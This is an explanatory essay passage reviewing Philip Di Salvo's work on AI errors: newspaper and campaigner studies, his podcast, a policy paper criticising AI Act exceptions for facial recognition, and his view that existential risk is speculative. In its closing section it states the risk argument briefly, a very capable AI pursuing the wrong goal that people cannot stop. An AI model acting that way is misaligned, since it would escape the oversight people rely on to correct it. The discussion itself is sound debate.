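This is a good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how common they are or whether a human official would make fewer. The project doesn't measure that either. Its studies are about how people understand and argue over AI errors. The team largely starts from the claim that algorithms misread people, and for the errors themselves relies mostly on other researchers, such as Joy Buolamwini, who studied racial bias in facial recognition.

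The team planned 100 in-depth interviews across the media, civil society and business, and has published reports on the first two. The business study covered only "critical tech entrepreneurs", and little of it seems to be public. According to The Human Error Project's *When machines fail us*, the team held a conference on 24 June 2024 to mark the end of the project, though the university has continued to list it as ongoing.

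### What newspapers wrote about AI errors

For the media study, the team read 520 articles from 15 general-interest newspapers in Germany, France and the UK, covering February 2020 to February 2022. Barassi explains in *AI Errors?* that they chose the three countries for their economic weight and because the researchers knew the languages. They used critical discourse analysis, which examines how language frames an issue and whose power the framing supports. The report came out in December 2022. Its first part covers errors in recognising faces, speech and emotions, and its second covers the consequences for work, policing, health and social media censorship.

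Patra, in *Reporting AI Errors?*, describes much of the coverage as sensationalist, with a lot of awe and fear at what machines could do, though journalists did ask whether algorithms could understand the variety of human lives. Reporters often compared a machine's mistakes with a human's, and often concluded that a person should oversee the system. They said less about human rights, or about how errors add to existing injustices.

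Patra, a doctoral researcher on the team, also points out that even a system with 97% accuracy gets 3% of cases wrong. If a government used it to assess 10,000 people, it would misjudge 300 of them.

The study has two limits that matter for Di Salvo's later arguments. The team selected articles that dealt with AI errors in profiling, so they can't say how much AI coverage ignored errors. Their sample also ends nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, after which coverage of AI grew and changed a great deal.

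Di Salvo is the last of the report's five authors. He joined the project in 2022, so he probably contributed more to the analysis and writing than to the design. He also helped present the results in an April 2023 article for the European Journalism Observatory and in a conference paper, *The Mediated Lives of AI errors* (Barassi and Di Salvo, 2023).

### What campaigners told the team

The second report, *Civil Society's Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe* (2024), is about European organisations that campaign on digital rights. Antje Scharenberg, who studies social movements, is its first author, followed by Barassi and Di Salvo. The team described the main organisations and interviewed activists and staff about how they understand AI errors and what they do about them.

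That announcement does not give the number of interviews, and neither does the article in which Di Salvo and Scharenberg presented the findings to the public. At an earlier stage, Scharenberg and Barassi (2022) drew on ten interviews and ten campaign websites for *Algorithmic Resistance in Europe and the Question of Collective Agency*. The final sample may have been larger. Scharenberg and Barassi found campaigners using three strategies: teaching people how algorithms affect them, pushing for regulation, and holding the users of algorithms to account.

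Di Salvo and Scharenberg report in *AI bias* that most of the interviewees thought AI was often racist, discriminatory and too crude in how it represented people. Many also saw its errors as symptoms of older social problems. Predictive policing, software that forecasts crime, is the clearest case. It learns from police records, so if officers have unfairly targeted a group, the software can rate that group as more dangerous and send officers back to it.

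Campaigners said that many people don't know when an algorithm is making decisions about them, or whom to blame if the decision is unfair. Some interviewees avoided the term "AI" and talked about "advanced statistics" or "automated decision-making". Some wanted a complete ban on uses like facial recognition in public spaces, while others doubted that any law could solve the problem.

Di Salvo and Scharenberg conclude that we should treat AI error as a political issue rather than a technological one. This seems too strong. Pocornie would have been better off with software that could detect her face, and better training data might have provided it. That wouldn't have settled whether a university should monitor students through their webcams at all, but the technical fault and the political question both needed attention. The interviewees also campaign against these systems for a living, so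 their agreement is better evidence about the movement than about how often the systems fail.

### Reporters on the critical AI beat

For his part of the project, Di Salvo interviewed reporters in Europe who cover what he calls the critical AI beat. They expose AI systems that fail and check claims about AI that have little to do with reality. He considers this a niche even within technology journalism. As an example, he cites an investigation in which The Markup, a US news site, found that predictive policing software was very bad at predicting crimes.

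He had noticed that journalism scholars mostly asked how AI would change newsrooms. He wanted to know how reporters were shaping the public's idea of AI and what assumptions they brought to the subject.

Only preliminary results seem to be public, and he hasn't said how many journalists he interviewed. He presented the results at the Future of Journalism conference in Cardiff in September 2023 and summarised them in an essay soon afterwards. The reporters regarded AI errors as "extremely real and significant" and as a possible sign of social conflicts that journalists would have to cover in future. That is unsurprising, since they specialise in AI's failures. It would be more interesting to know how they decide that something counts as an error and how they check companies' claims. The newest posts on The Human Error Project's website, which run to July 2025, are about the podcast.

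### "Machines That Fail Us"

Di Salvo is the main host of this English-language podcast. Its ten episodes are about half an hour each. The first season ran from March to July 2024 with a grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation's Agora programme, which funds communication between researchers and the public. The university's communications department supported the second, from January to July 2025, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Machines that fail us*.

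The first season followed the research project closely. After an episode with the team, Di Salvo talked to Melissa Heikkilä, then a senior reporter at MIT Technology Review, about how well journalists cover AI. The University of St. Gallen's *Machines That Fail Us #2* (2024) started from the premise that AI is surrounded by both hype and fear, and that reporters should explain its real limits and dangers. In the season's last episode, he and Frederike Kaltheuner, an adviser to the AI Now Institute, discussed what it would take to build AI with different data and business models from those of the big technology companies.

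The second season covered wider subjects, including disinformation, art and the climate. In February 2025 his guest was Adio Dinika of the Distributed AI Research Institute, who studies the workers behind AI systems. These workers label data and filter out toxic material so that chatbots can give safe and useful answers. Many work in exploitative conditions in the Global South, as the producers explain in Wissenschaftspodcasts' *Podcast "Machines that fail us"*. Di Salvo typically takes a technology that looks automatic and asks about the people who make it work or are affected by it.

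The podcast's producers ask whether AI systems judge people impartially and immediately answer that they don't. None of the nine guests from outside the project is known mainly for work on existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Listeners would hear a lot about present harms but not the strongest argument for worrying about larger ones.

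### "Entirely speculative"

Di Salvo discussed those larger risks in *There's a Struggle over AI and Journalism Is at the Center*, the essay he wrote after the Cardiff conference. He writes that entrepreneurs and policymakers tend to describe AI as an alien superpower that could transform or even destroy the world. He calls these existential concerns "entirely speculative". They often depend, he says, on a conscious superintelligence, possibly hostile to humans, that exists only in science fiction and most probably always will.

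He mainly objects that this kind of talk hides the harm AI systems are already doing, such as discriminating against people and making existing inequalities worse on a large scale. He also believes that the media are where society is deciding what role AI should have, so it matters which dangers journalists choose to write about.

He returned to the subject in a May 2024 policy paper on the AI Act for the Hermes Center and The Good Lobby Italia, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on public-interest law. Di Salvo described existential risks there as "for the moment still mostly speculative" (in Italian, *al momento ancora per lo più speculativa*). This leaves more room for doubt than "entirely", and the paper contains no forecast about superintelligence. But he still gives priority to well-documented dangers to fairness and equality, which he contrasts with existential risks and wants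 governments to address when they apply the Act.

### Facial recognition and the AI Act

Much of the policy paper is about surveillance, a subject he knew from reporting on the cameras in Como. He makes four objections to using facial recognition for surveillance and control:

1. It makes mistakes.
2. It is intrusive by nature.
3. It encourages "function creep", in which an authority gradually uses a technology for more than its original purpose.
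4. It has a logic of oppression and control built into it, whatever the context.

The first objection becomes weaker as the software improves. The second and third may become stronger, because more accurate software is better at tracking people. The fourth is the most sweeping, and he states it without much argument. It's hard to see why looking for a kidnapped child would be oppressive in itself. The stronger worry is the third objection, that the police might use the same cameras for other things.

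The AI Act bans real-time facial recognition in public places in principle, but Di Salvo objects to the exceptions. Police can use it, with authorisation from a court or an independent authority, to investigate at least 16 kinds of crime, from terrorism and murder to environmental offences. They can also use it to look for victims and missing people, or to prevent a threat to life. The Act doesn't apply to military and national security uses. Its rules on searching stored images are also looser, and the German organisation AlgorithmWatch warned that suspicion of any crime might be enough to justify a search.

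He reports that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, objects that the Act creates weaker rules for people crossing borders. Employers and schools may not use software that claims to recognise emotions, but police and immigration authorities may. Several large EU databases on migrants and travellers don't have to comply until 2030. European companies can still export systems that the Act bans in the EU.

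The dispute over supervision was specific to Italy. In March 2024 the government announced that two agencies, AgID for digital administration and ACN for cybersecurity, would enforce the Act. The government appoints the heads of both. The Garante objected that the job needed an independent authority and should go to the Garante itself. It had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its point was reasonable, since the police and other public bodies are among the main users of the systems in question.

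Not all of this is Di Salvo's own opinion. He wrote the text under the supervision of Hermes and The Good Lobby, and much of the criticism of the Act comes from groups that he quotes. The chapter on supervision draws on an earlier document by the two organisations and Privacy Network. The 12 recommendations at the end are those of Hermes and The Good Lobby, not Di Salvo's personal demands, although his analysis points in the same direction. The organisations ask for a ban on facial recognition, without exceptions. If the authorities use it anyway, they want the Interior Ministry to publish the technology's error rates and the crimes involved. They also want an independent supervisor, and they want journalists and human rights observers to have access to information about how police algorithms work.

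The criticisms of police and border exceptions have held up fairly well. In *Automating authority*, a report published a year later for the civil liberties group Statewatch, Jones and Lanneau (2025) described the EU as building infrastructure for "security AI" out of public view.

### Do larger risks distract from present ones?

Di Salvo is right that algorithms can do serious harm today, and that matters whether or not claims about superintelligence are true. A man in Michigan, for example, spent a night in detention because an AI system wrongly identified him. But his wrongful arrest isn't evidence against a larger danger later. The two concerns could conflict if talking about one hides the other, as Di Salvo claims, but he gives little evidence for this.

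The newspaper study doesn't provide it, because its articles predate ChatGPT and the debate about human extinction that followed. Others shared his impression. In *How Not to*, Kayser-Bril (2024) complained that European media had spread a story of apocalyptic AI without tangible evidence. He and his colleagues at AlgorithmWatch tried to measure newspaper coverage with a large language model but failed.

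Di Salvo's own account of the AI Act suggests that the two concerns are compatible. Lawmakers negotiated much of it in 2023, when, he says, people often associated AI with existential risk. They still banned social scoring and some predictive policing, and required the developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. He says the rules for these models ended up too weak because of company lobbying and governments worried about competitiveness. He doesn't trace any of the loopholes to people who feared superintelligence, most of whom would have wanted stricter rules for powerful models too.

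He also leaves out an important group, academics, when he attributes these fears to entrepreneurs and policymakers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, decided to concentrate entirely on the risks of AI after seeing ChatGPT. He asks people who find the danger too uncertain whether they would board a plane that had a 10% chance of crashing, a question Creatori di Futuro used in the title of *Il monito di Yoshua Bengio, tra i padri dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

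A danger doesn't have to be likely to justify precautions if the loss would be great enough. Di Salvo could answer that engineers know how often planes crash, whereas any figure for AI is a guess. That's a fair objection to the number, but it isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero, and a disaster that would be irreversible the first time it happened can't have a track record. The argument requires only a very capable system that pursues the wrong goal and that people can't stop, whether or not it is conscious or hostile.

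His forecast about superintelligence, made in 2023 when ChatGPT was about a year old at most, has aged worse than the rest of the essay. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent could complete 2.5% of its freelance projects to a professional standard. Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

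A system that still falls short on most of those projects isn't superintelligent in the usual sense of being better than people at almost everything. So events haven't refuted him, but "most probably always" now looks badly overconfident. Italian readers could find the subject treated seriously by 2025, when the computer scientist Nello Cristianini published *Sovrumano* ("Superhuman"). According to Donghi's *La superintelligenza artificiale* (2025), Cristianini opens the book by asking whether a machine can be more intelligent than a human being.

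Progress in mathematics does little to refute his claim that AI will always be bad at "reading humans". A computer can check every step of a proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a particular person would have committed a crime, and the records the software learns from may already be unfair.

Di Salvo doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he would still make the 2023 forecast. The closest thing to a later statement is the podcast he hosted in May 2025 with Mariana Valente, a law professor at St. Gallen, about regulation in Brazil. The producers write in the episode notes that the risks of AI are "no longer hypothetical", but they mean misinformation and algorithmic discrimination.
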